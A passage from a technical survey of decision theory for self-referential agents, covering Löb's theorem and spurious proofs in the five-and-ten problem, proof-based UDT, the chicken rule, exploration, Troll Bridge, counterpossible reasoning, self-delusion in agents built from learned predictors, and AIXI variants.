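This is hard to avoid in standard probability theory, which assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including what a given program does with a given input.

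An agent that relies on proofs has a different problem. In formal logic, "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false. If the agent takes the $5 instead of the $10, then "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" and "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" are both true.

### A proof that the $10 is worth nothing

Demski and Garrabrant write the agent as a short program A() and its world as another program U(), which computes the payoff:

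```
A():
  search for a long time for a proof of any sentence like
    "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
    (x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10)
  if there is a proof with x > y:  return 5
  otherwise:                       return 10

U():
  if A() = 10:  return 10
  if A() = 5:   return 5
```

Each program can refer to the other through quining, a standard trick that lets code contain a description of itself. The agent takes the $10 unless it can prove that taking the $5 pays more. If its search for a proof is long enough, however, it always takes the $5.

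The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. One might expect a formal system of mathematics to be able to prove, of any sentence, that if the sentence is provable then it is true. Löb showed that a system can prove this only of sentences that it can also prove outright. So if the system can show that a proof of S would make S true, it can prove S. With □S for "S is provable", the theorem is

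□(□S → S) → □S.

The system here is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express facts about programs. The usual argument for the theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Suppose L is provable. PA can check proofs, so it can prove that L is provable, and combining this with L gives a proof of S. By assumption, if S is provable, then S is true. So if L is provable, S is true, which is equivalent to L. PA has now proved L, so L is provable, and S follows.

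Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The agent's mistake then takes seven steps:

1. Suppose that PA proves S.
2. The agent's search finds the proof. It has x = 5 and y = 0, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The agent gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of S has a false premise and is also true.
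5. A proof of S would therefore make S true. PA can establish this itself, because steps 1 to 4 rely only on the code of two short programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

None of these steps contains a logical error. S is true, but only because the agent never takes the $10, so it is useless as a guide to choosing. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent won't be corrected by further thought, because S is a theorem, or by experience, because it never takes the $10 and so never sees what happens when it does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this work began, cited Löb's theorem so often that it published a guide explaining why. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the theorem illustrates the basic self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

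The example is slightly unfair, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because the agent needs a proof to take the $5 but takes the $10 by default. They also consider an agent that looks for any proof about the payoffs of its actions, starting with the shortest, and then takes the action with the higher proven payoff. It takes the $10 here, because the true payoffs are very easy to prove. But if someone replaces U() with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse, the true proofs get longer while the spurious ones barely lengthen, so the shortest proof is spurious again.

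People don't have this trouble. Someone who is certain that she will take the $10 may believe something absurd about the alternative, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the $5", but this does no harm because it only discourages her from taking the worse option. The formal agent goes wrong because its equally absurd beliefs are about the better option.

### Proof-based UDT

Soares and Fallenstein use a similar search for proofs to define updateless decision theory. Their algorithm takes a description of an environment E(), which computes an outcome, and of an agent A() inside it, which computes an action:

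```
UDT(E, A):
  for each outcome o, from best to worst:
    for each action a:
      if PA proves "if A() = a, then E() = o":  return a
  return the first action on the list
```

In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical copy, the possible outcomes are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The algorithm first looks for a proof that cooperating leads to 3, then for a proof that defecting does. It finds neither, because the copy makes the same choice as the agent. It then looks for a proof that cooperating leads to 2, finds one, and cooperates. In retro blackmail, it first looks for a way to lose nothing and finds a proof that refusing achieves this.

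Unlike FDT's graphs, this algorithm doesn't require anyone to identify the agent's copies in advance, because the proof identifies them, however well they are disguised. It does need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can always determine whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best action, not write a program that can be run.

The definition fails for some very simple agents. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes 3, 2 and 1, and the agent is a program that always outputs Low. PA can prove that this program doesn't output Med, so it can also prove "if the program outputs Med, the outcome is 3", because the premise is false. If the algorithm checks Med before High, it identifies Med as the program's best action. It is unclear what the right answer would mean, since a program that ignores its surroundings has no alternatives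 in any ordinary sense. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

Proof-based UDT does not make this mistake about itself, as Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed in 2014. If PA could prove that the algorithm doesn't take some action a, it could also prove that taking a leads to the best outcome. Since the algorithm looks for the best outcome first, it would return either a or another action for which it had already found such a proof. It can't return a, because PA would then have proved something false. If it returns the other action, the premise "the algorithm takes this action" is true, so the best outcome does follow. Otherwise, PA cannot rule out any action, and the proofs that the algorithm finds are genuine.

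Proof-based UDT therefore takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem. Because of the order in which it searches, a proof that it won't take an action would make that action look as good as possible, so the algorithm would take it and contradict the proof. For the first agent, the proof that it wouldn't take the $10 made the $10 look worthless, so it took the $5, consistent with the proof.

This success requires proofs, which may not exist if outcomes depend on chance or if other agents are searching for proofs about what the algorithm will do. Even with every proof it needs, the algorithm can do badly against an opponent who reasons about it in general terms. Soares and Fallenstein take an example from Vladimir Slepnev. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets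 anything. The human doesn't know how UDT works but has heard that it is an excellent predictor. She reasons that it will foresee a 9 and settle for 1, so she writes 9. The agent simulates her, sees the 9 and writes 1.

All the agent's proofs in this game are valid. Because she writes 9, the agent earns $1 by writing 1 and nothing by writing anything higher. It does worse because it can predict her in detail and so treats her number as settled, while she expects it to respond to whatever she writes. This is another commitment race, and the human wins it even though she can't simulate anyone.

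### Acting against any proof of one's own choice

Another repair keeps an agent from knowing its choice in advance. Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and if it finds one, it immediately takes that action. The blog post *Troll Bridge* calls this the chicken rule, after the game of Chicken. If PA is consistent, the agent never finds such a proof, because it would then take the action, and PA would prove both that it does and that it doesn't.

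The rule blocks the bad argument in the five-and-ten problem at step 2. A proof of S no longer guarantees that the agent takes the $5, because the agent takes the $10 if it finds a proof that it won't take the $10. It would find such a proof only if PA were inconsistent, but PA cannot prove its own consistency, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931. PA therefore can't prove that a proof of S would make S true, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

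The drawback is a clause that makes the agent act for no good reason if its logic fails. The agent never uses this clause in ordinary circumstances, but it must still consider it when reasoning about why it might take an action.

### Reading the alternative as a malfunction

People often suggest that the problem can't arise in practice because no agent is completely certain of what it will do. Even a program that knows its code perfectly can't know that its hardware will run the code correctly. The probability that it takes the $10 is then slightly above zero, so it can condition on taking the $10.

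Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why this often doesn't help. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still follow the spurious proof in that 95% case. And although giving an action a small probability ensures that its conditional expectation is defined, the expectation may not be sensible, because the agent may draw the wrong conclusion from supposing that it acts out of character.

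Yudkowsky and Soares's cosmic-ray case has this structure, and the result depends on how sure the agent is of its choice. Suppose that a ray damages the agent's circuits in one choice out of a million, that a damaged agent picks a note at random, and that repairs cost $100. If the agent thinks there is only a one in a billion chance that it would take the $10 for any other reason, it concludes with 99.8% confidence that taking the $10 would mean it is damaged, and it expects to lose about $90 by doing so. Its estimates are all accurate, because an agent that reasons this way takes the $10 only when something has gone wrong.

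An agent that was less sure of its choice would avoid the trap. If it thought there was a one in a thousand chance that it would take the $10 for ordinary reasons, it would put the chance of damage from taking the $10 at only 0.05%, and would take it. But a designer can't rely on this, because the agent grows more certain of its choice as it reasons. FDT avoids the trap only if the agent can suppose a different output without supposing a malfunction, and nobody yet knows how to define that.

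### Learning by trying every action

An agent that sometimes took the $10 would find out what that action pays. Machine-learning researchers often make an agent choose at random a small fraction of the time, a method called epsilon-exploration. If the agent faces similar problems often enough, it can then base its estimates for every action on experience. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to foresee when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. One way to ensure this is to have the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure which one it will take. The chicken rule is similar, but applies only when the agent is completely certain.

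Random trials show what happens when an agent does something unexpectedly, which may differ from what happens when it does the same thing routinely. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants a guard who would not steal even if it could get away with it. A single random theft might be profitable, since the interviewer could not have predicted it and might see no point in punishing it. But if the agent learned from this to steal regularly, no one who read its code would hire it.

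Newcomb's problem illustrates the effect. Suppose the predictor knows what the agent usually does but can't tell when it will explore. An agent that usually takes one box gets $1,000,000, and on the rare rounds when it takes both it gets $1,001,000. It learns that taking both is better and switches. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent usually gets $1,000, and when it explores by taking one box it gets nothing. It therefore never learns to switch back. By exploring, the agent has arrived at the causal theorist's estimates, and it now usually gets $999,000 less per round than it did before switching.

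*An environment for studying counterfactuals*, a post on an online forum, says that exploration fails because of this kind of predictor. It considers having the agent explore at an early stage of its reasoning, so that a predictor who simulates that stage also sees the exploration. But at later stages the agent knows that it did not take the action, so it again has to condition on something it knows to be false. One commenter calls exploration a hack. In their view, it makes sense over many rounds, when early trials provide information for later ones, but in a single choice it only keeps the probabilities above zero. The commenter would prefer a theory based on the natural uncertainty of an agent that hasn't finished thinking.

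Exploration can also be dangerous. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski points out that an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of pressing the button each round, it would have about a 63% chance of pressing it within the first 1,000 rounds.

### Changing the logic or adding probabilities

Löb's theorem rests on a few assumptions about provability, so a designer might look for a logic where at least one of them fails. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the problem affects far more than agents that search for proofs. Game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers usually model knowledge with logics in which an agent knows that whatever it knows is true. If the agent can also form sentences about its own knowledge, Löb's theorem applies, and the agent knows every sentence,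 including false ones. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid this while keeping a recognisable account of knowledge and belief. They would not directly help the agent in the five-and-ten problem, because that agent searches for proofs in PA, where Löb's theorem holds whatever logic describes the agent's knowledge.

Another option is to stop requiring proof. Löb's theorem also makes it hard for an agent that must prove its actions safe to trust its own future reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that this obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches results on when such agents keep their properties over time. An agent that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't proved might also avoid the five-and-ten problem, since it could be unsure of its own choice without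 any cosmic rays. The leading method for assigning such probabilities is logical induction, which simulates a market where simple programs bet on mathematical statements.

When Soares and Fallenstein wrote about proof-based UDT, there was no satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty. Logical induction has since provided one, but it doesn't settle what an agent should expect from an action it won't take. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent can work out its own next action even if it is far from knowing all of logic.

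### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to the researcher Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem that defeats the chicken rule, exploration and logical uncertainty together. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. Crossing safely is worth 10, and wading through the stream is worth 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", the troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10.

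In the first version, the agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest payoff, and the troll blows up the bridge only if PA is inconsistent. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10 but crosses anyway. Given its code, it must also have proved that crossing leads to something better. PA has then proved two different payoffs for something that really happens, so PA is inconsistent. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, so it wades through the stream.

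The refusal is reasonable for this agent. It acts only on proofs, and it can't prove that its own logic is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. But that should leave it unsure what would happen if it crossed. Instead, it is certain that the bridge would explode, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

A second version uses an agent that should be able to take a risk. It assigns probabilities, gives probability zero to anything it can refute, and crosses under the chicken rule if its probability of crossing is zero. Otherwise it picks the action with the higher expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose again that the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10. It would then prefer the stream, so if it crossed, it would be because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. As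 before, it follows by Löb's theorem that the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, so it values crossing at −10.

With these payoffs, an agent that weighed the risk would cross whenever it thought the bridge more likely than not to hold. If the penalty for the explosion were only a millionth of a unit, a one in ten million chance of a safe crossing would be enough. The agent in the second version refuses even then, because it has concluded that the worse outcome is certain if it crosses.

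Random exploration also fails if the troll counts it as a dumb reason. An agent that uses logical induction and explores may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof. After that, it never chooses to cross again. An agent that learns only from rewards and doesn't reason about proofs can get across if its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough. The problem therefore comes from the agent's logical reasoning.

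*Troll Bridge* compares the problem to the smoking lesion. An inconsistent logic corresponds to the lesion, crossing to smoking, and the troll to cancer. The agent gives up a benefit because taking it would be bad news about itself. Proof-based reasoning resembles EDT in this respect, since both evaluate an action by adding it to what the agent knows and working out what follows. The tickle defence doesn't help here, because the agent can't examine its own logic for faults the way a smoker can notice a craving.

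One reader of the post thought the agent's reasoning was sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it has proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The reply in the comments compares the agent to a chess player, who has to work out where an unusual move leads before deciding whether it is crazy. If she starts by assuming that only a crazy player would make the move, she will expect to play badly afterwards and reject it. This reasoning is circular, since the move looks crazy only because she avoids it.

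The reply seems right as a rule for evaluating actions, but it doesn't provide a working replacement. Without the chicken rule, spurious proofs return, and they are much more common than trolls. An earlier version of the problem targeted a different fix. Scott Garrabrant had conjectured that proof length could separate genuine consequences of an action from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and any other action yields 5. In this world, a spurious consequence can pass Garrabrant's test.

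In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, its author says that cases like the troll's are not high on the list of practical worries and might matter only if an alien superintelligence set out to trick an AI system built by humans. The problem is a test for theories of what would happen if an agent acted differently, and it may be too hard for any theory to pass.

### Whether correct logical counterfactuals exist

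Some impossible suppositions seem to make sense. Computer scientists do not know whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Soares and Fallenstein observe that if P did equal NP, much of the cryptography on the internet would fail, and that this judgement would still seem sound if somebody proved that P does not equal NP. Formal logic can't explain why, because in logic a false statement implies everything, including that the cryptography would survive.

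Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* argues that FDT needs such suppositions less often than its creators thought. The phrase "my decision procedure gives a different output" has two readings. It can be about one particular mathematical function, which could no more give a different output than 8 could be 9. Or it can be about whichever procedure the agent uses, just as "the number of planets could have been nine" is about whatever number of planets there is. The second reading involves nothing impossible, because the agent might have used another procedure. Kocurek holds that this reading is enough for FDT's main verdicts and suits humans, who rarely know what procedure they follow.

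The two readings coincide for an agent that is certain which function it runs and would remain certain while supposing that its procedure gave a different output. Kocurek thinks that people are rarely this certain, but that it may be reasonable to assume that AI systems with access to their own source code are. FDT's advocates had such systems in mind from the start, so their theory needs impossible suppositions in the cases they designed it for.

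Kocurek, who favours causal decision theory, nevertheless thinks the difficulty can be solved. Wolfgang Schwarz had worried that supposing the impossible would break the rules of probability. If an agent supposes that A is both true and false, it seems to assign probability 1 to both A and "not A", although their probabilities must add up to 1. Kocurek replies that this confuses two meanings of "not". The agent may use the word in an unusual way inside the supposition, while the theorist describing the agent's probabilities uses it in the ordinary way. An agent can therefore suppose something impossible by reinterpreting the words that express it, and then work out what else is true under the new interpretation.

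Many interpretations are possible, and Kocurek leaves open what makes some of them reasonable. In the five-and-ten problem, the natural choice is to let "A() = 10" be true and keep the rule that U() pays $10 when A() = 10. In Newcomb's problem, the agent must also decide whether to reinterpret the predictor's calculation of the same function. It takes one box if it does and both if it doesn't. Reinterpretation makes both suppositions coherent but doesn't determine which one to use. Kocurek suggests that artificial agents might learn from experience which kinds of supposition serve them best, though experience can mislead them, as it did the exploring agent in Newcomb's problem.

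A more radical view is that no counterfactuals are correct, and that perhaps each agent invents its own. Demski and Garrabrant point out that anyone who describes a decision problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, so that a different agent could be put in its place. From outside, it is easy to say what that other agent would have received. But the agent itself is part of the world and can't observe what would happen if something else stood in its place. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that the radical view settles the matter, since intelligent agents do something when they make decisions and nobody can yet say what it is. That is also why they study agents that know their own actions. The example exposes a gap in the theory even where everything about the world is known, and their motive isn't fear that future machines will get stuck taking $5 notes.

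In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski develops this subjective view by comparing it to probability theory, where mathematicians made progress by asking which sets of beliefs are coherent without first settling which beliefs are correct. A theory of counterfactuals could likewise start with very weak rules, such as that if an agent believes an action would lead to some outcome, and it takes that action, then the outcome must happen. Such rules allow an agent to keep believing that taking the $10 note would get it $10, even after it proves that it won't take the note.

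Demski thinks such weak rules allow too much. Suppose the prizes in Newcomb's problem are $1 and $10, and the predictor is perfect. An agent with causal beliefs takes only the big box as an experiment and gets $10. It concludes that the big box was already full and that taking both would have paid $11. Nothing it sees can refute this, because it didn't take both.

Demski uses a Dutch book to rule out such beliefs. It applies whenever an agent's counterfactual expectation for an action differs from its conditional one. Demski's argument would apply to any outcome model, whereas Oesterheld and Conitzer's box sale exploits causal reasoning in particular. Suppose that before choosing, the agent in the small Newcomb's problem thinks it equally likely that it will take one box or both. The expected value of taking both is $1 + 0.5 × $10 = $6 by causal reasoning, but only $1 by conditioning.

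A bookmaker offers the agent a ticket. If the agent takes both boxes, the ticket pays $6 minus whatever the agent gets from them. If it takes one box, the ticket pays nothing. Before choosing, the agent bets by its ordinary probabilities. It sees a 50% chance of taking both boxes, in which case the ticket would pay $5, so it values the ticket at $2.50 and buys it for $1. At the moment of choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for 50 cents. The agent now evaluates its options causally. It expects $6 from taking both boxes, so it expects the ticket to pay nothing whichever option it chooses. It therefore sells the ticket and loses 50 cents on the two trades.

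A causal theorist can reply that an agent that expected the second offer would turn down the first. This would save the agent 50 cents, but it would still value the same ticket at $2.50 before the choice and at nothing during it. More importantly, the argument works only if the agent gives the action some probability. If the agent is certain that it won't take both boxes, it won't pay anything for the ticket. The argument therefore doesn't constrain what an agent that is certain to take the $5 should believe about the $10, which is the case that most needs a rule.

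The argument also seems to lead back to EDT, whose reasoning fails at Troll Bridge. Demski proposes that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones in situations that actually arise, but that the agent should not calculate the first from the second. Suppose that both of an agent's expectations are 10 for crossing the bridge and 0 for the stream. The Troll Bridge argument begins by supposing that the agent has proved that crossing leads to −10. Under that supposition, its conditional expectation for crossing would fall to −10, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at 10. The agent might then cross because crossing looked like a good idea, and the troll would have no reason to blow up the bridge. A proof that crossing leads to −10 would therefore no longer make that outcome true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Since no such proof exists, the conditional expectation also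 stays at 10, and the two expectations agree.

The problem could be changed so that the troll blows up the bridge whenever the two measures differ. Demski answers that this troll would punish every agent that decides differently from EDT, while EDT agents don't cross anyway. No agent could get across, so the problem would no longer show a fault in anyone's reasoning. The proposal still needs a rule that makes the two measures agree in real situations without forcing them to agree inside the proof. Demski had not constructed one when the post appeared, and described the theory as a sketch with the mathematics still to be worked out.

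## Agents built from a learned predictor

In the cases so far, the agent starts with a table of probabilities, a causal graph or a program that describes its world. Many AI systems instead learn their outcome model from data. A developer trains a network to predict the next item in long records of actions and observations. The system takes whatever action the network predicts a capable agent would take next. Such a system learns what follows an action when somebody else takes it, which may differ from what follows when the system itself takes it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog.

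### A demonstrator who knew where the prize was

A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. A demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. Records of her choices show which box she opened and what she found, but not what she knew. A network trained on these records correctly predicts that she will open each box half the time and win every time.

The network now has to act for itself. It can't tell where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. Its own action then becomes part of the record from which it makes its next prediction, and it treats that action like one of the demonstrator's. She would have opened box 1 only if the prize was there, so the network becomes certain that it has won:

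P(prize | opens box 1) = 1

P(prize | do(opens box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion. Their rule for avoiding it is that an agent should condition on what it observes but treat its own past actions as interventions. Let θ be a hypothesis about the hidden facts, a an action and o the observation that follows. The agent's new confidence in θ is proportional to

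conditioning: P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The extra factor, P(a | θ), is the probability that the demonstrator would take the action if θ were true. It is useful evidence about θ when she chooses the action, but not when the agent has chosen it without her knowledge.

Bad results do not always correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling machine with five arms, in which the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitating agent gives each arm a 20% chance of being the best, pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as an intervention, its confidence that arm 3 is the best falls to about 8%. If it conditions on the pull, its confidence rises to 33%, because the demonstrator is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it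 is the best, while a loss is three times as likely if it isn't. Each losing pull of arm 3 therefore doubles the odds that it, rather than any particular other arm, is the best.

In three simulated runs of 20 rounds, the conditioning agent settled on the best arm in one and mostly pulled a wrong arm in the other two. The intervening agent was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of every run.

The two methods agree if the agent can see the hidden facts or its observations soon reveal them, so Ortega and colleagues expect the delusion to be negligible in many domains. Language models are more prone to it when a prompt omits a lot of context. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that guesses that someone named Maxwell wrote a research paper. People who name an author in writing have usually checked, so once the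 model has written its guess, it may treat the guess as established and build on it.

### Training on the agent's own actions

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy that requires a demonstrator during training. The agent predicts her next action, then samples an action from that prediction and takes it. She then reveals what she would have done, and the training penalises the agent for having given that action a low probability. Because the record contains actions that the agent chose without knowing the hidden facts, the network learns not to treat those actions as clues to the facts.

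Stored records cannot replace the demonstrator. If she opened box 1 in a record and the agent opens box 2, the record does not show what the agent would have found. The trainer can't switch to another record that starts with box 2, because the prize was in a different place that time. Adding more records does not help, and Ortega and colleagues left learning from records alone as an open problem.

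Douglas and colleagues retrain the network on its own actions, rather than the demonstrator's, and on the results. They tested this on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten settings of the code were the same in every game and five varied, and the demonstrators knew the whole code. A small network trained on their games learned to predict that the lock would open once it had set the last five switches, even though its settings were guesses. Retraining cut the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between the predicted and true chances of success, from 1.39 to 0.18. The network's success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still had no access to the whole code.

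An agent can be just as wrong about its own future actions. Douglas and colleagues describe a game of three rounds in which a player picks a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round gives an even chance of winning whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Two thirds of the winners started with a heart, because most players who started with a diamond picked a heart later and lost. When asked to play like a winner, the model therefore starts with a heart two times out of three. But if it started with a diamond, it would play two more and win. It undervalues the diamond because it predicts that its later moves will be as random as those of the players in its data.

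Retraining helps here too. If the model repeatedly learns from its own winning games, the share that start with a diamond rises from one third to a half, then to two thirds, then to four fifths. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy. They also stress that a larger model trained on the original data would make the same mistakes, because the predictions are already correct for that data.

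Later experiments on language models found a related effect. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long series of simple steps and found that errors in a model's earlier output made further errors more likely. Asking the model to check its work did not fully solve the problem. Deleting older turns from the model's context helped, but only because the task did not require them. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect did not depend on model size among Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

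These results fit the idea that a model treats its own output as evidence about who is writing. A page full of mistakes suggests a careless author, who will probably make more. But the experiments do not test the mistake in the prize game, because the task has no hidden fact that a demonstrator knew. A direct test would compare a model's confidence after its own random guess with its confidence after an informed person's choice.

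### AIXI and three theories for longer plans

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, introduced in 2000, is an idealised learning agent that no real computer could run. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. It updates these weights using its percepts, meaning its observations and rewards, and plans for the highest total reward. AIXI avoids self-delusion by design, because each of its hypotheses takes the agent's actions as inputs and predicts only the percepts. An action is therefore never evidence about which hypothesis is true. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a video game player who presses buttons and watches the screen but does not believe that the game is simulating her.

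A real AI system is part of the world it acts in, and hidden facts about that world can influence its actions. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, worked out how such an agent might plan over many steps. Let h be its history so far, a its next action, π its plan for later actions and e its next percept. Their three theories predict that percept in different ways:

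action-evidential: P(e | h, a)

policy-evidential: P(e | h, a, π)

causal: P(e | h, do(a)).

An action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence, while a policy-evidential agent also treats its plans as evidence. Causal decision theory needs only one version, because intervening on later actions provides no evidence about earlier percepts.

All three theories still treat past actions as evidence. If Everitt and colleagues' causal agent used a model trained on the gambling demonstrator, it would evaluate its next pull correctly but misinterpret all its previous ones. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the agent's model is accurate, including about how the agent tends to act.

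They separate the theories with a longer version of the smoking lesion, in which a parasite makes people fond of cats. The agent has a 50% chance of being infected. Seeing a doctor has a utility of -4 and cures any infection, while an untreated infection has a utility of -10. An agent that skips the doctor always meets a kitten if it is healthy, but has only a 20% chance of meeting one if it is infected. Petting the kitten has a utility of 1, and 80% of infected agents pet it, compared with 20% of healthy ones.

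| Theory | Value of skipping the doctor | Sees the doctor? | Would pet a kitten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | −4.3 | Yes | No |
| Policy-evidential | −3.5 | No | No |
| Causal | −4.4 | Yes | Yes |

Both evidential agents would refuse to pet a kitten, because petting it would be evidence of infection. The action-evidential agent doesn't count its refusal as evidence of health until it meets a kitten, so it still puts its risk of infection at 50% when it decides whether to see the doctor. The policy-evidential agent treats its plan to refuse as evidence that it is healthy, so it skips the doctor and saves the fee. But half of all agents are infected whatever they plan, so agents that skip the doctor and refuse kittens lose 5 on average.

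The figure of −3.5 depends on an arbitrary detail. In the formal model, an agent that meets no kitten still makes a second choice, which has no effect. Everitt and colleagues give each option a 50% chance, and this halves the weight of the cases in which the agent is infected and meets no kitten. If the agent were certain to make the choice in its plan, skipping the doctor would be worth about −5.1, and the agent would see the doctor. Their conclusion that it skips the doctor is more secure if the agent conditions directly on being the kind of agent that would refuse a kitten. It then puts its risk of infection at 20%, and skipping the doctor is worth −2.

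Everitt and colleagues also let the agent look inside the opaque box in Newcomb's problem before choosing. Looking makes no difference to a causal agent, which takes both boxes anyway. An action-evidential agent would take both boxes once it knew what was inside, so it expects $501,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it doesn't. It would therefore pay up to $489,000 to avoid looking, even though looking is free.

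Everitt and colleagues judge decision theories by how much utility agents end up with. They conclude that neither causal nor evidential decision theory is adequate, since causal agents lose in Newcomb's problem and evidential agents lose in the parasite problem. Their mathematics also shows why an agent can't learn from records alone what its interventions would do. Any model with hidden facts has a counterpart that assigns the same probabilities to everything visible but treats the hidden facts as chance. Evidential agents act the same way under both models, but a causal agent may not, because under the counterpart it always agrees with the action-evidential agent. Somebody therefore has to decide which uncertainty belongs to hidden facts, and Everitt and colleagues knew of no general rule for this.

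### When actions count as data about the world

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its actions along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. Given a history h and a proposed action a, it weights each hypothesis i in proportion to

w_i × P_i(h, a),

where w_i is the hypothesis's initial weight and P_i(h, a) is the probability it gave to everything so far, including the proposed action. A hypothesis can therefore gain weight by predicting the agent's actions well, even if it predicts percepts badly. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a form of action-evidential decision theory.

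A mathematical test of AIXI and joint AIXI uses perhaps the simplest environment possible, in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and its percept is the same digit. AIXI learns that the percept matches its action. For joint AIXI, there is a sequence of actions along which its probability for the correct percept never settles at 1, and its probability for the whole series of percepts shrinks towards zero. No program could generate this sequence, so an imaginary adversary has to choose it.

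Part of the trouble is that some programs in the mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Normalising rescales them to add up to 1. With this change, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment that a program can compute, even if an adversary chooses the actions. In the copying environment, the missing probability had therefore gone to the possibility that the sequence would end, not to the wrong digit. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but they leave this open.

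Wyeth and Hutter also do not know how joint AIXI would behave in practice, when it chooses its own actions and may never produce the adversary's sequence. They briefly describe a variant that updates the weight of each hypothesis only on how well it predicted the percepts, which amounts to Ortega and colleagues' rule for past actions. The variant gives any series of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI gives it, so it does not fail in the copying environment. It still allows hypotheses in which the agent's next action is evidence about hidden facts, and they note that it seems to give some weight to both causal and evidential reasoning.

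### Agents with a model of themselves

Meulemans and colleagues are more optimistic about predicting actions and percepts together. Their 2025 framework, embedded universal predictive intelligence, replaces AIXI's environments with "universes", which are hypotheses that describe the agent as well as everything around it. As the agent acts and observes, it learns both what its world is like and what kind of agent it is.

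The agent's choices then become evidence about other agents that resemble it. Two AI systems may be alike because they run on the same base model or because they independently found the same solution to a problem. Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent that prefers simple hypotheses expects some resemblance to other agents before it has met any, because a universe containing two similar programs has a shorter description than one containing two unrelated programs.

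Meulemans and colleagues list several benefits besides the cooperation that this evidential reasoning allows between similar agents. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the environment follows fixed rules, which is false if other agents in it are also learning. An embedded agent can instead predict how the others will change. Embedded agents can also predict one another consistently, even though each prediction depends on what the others predict. Guaranteeing these benefits requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent's hypotheses must include the universe it is in. They meet this requirement with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult it.

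Agents that meet this condition eventually play what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is approximately best given its beliefs, including those about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices. These beliefs can be wrong about actions that no agent takes. In an embedded equilibrium, each policy is best given the actual correlations, but the paper's convergence result covers only the subjective kind.

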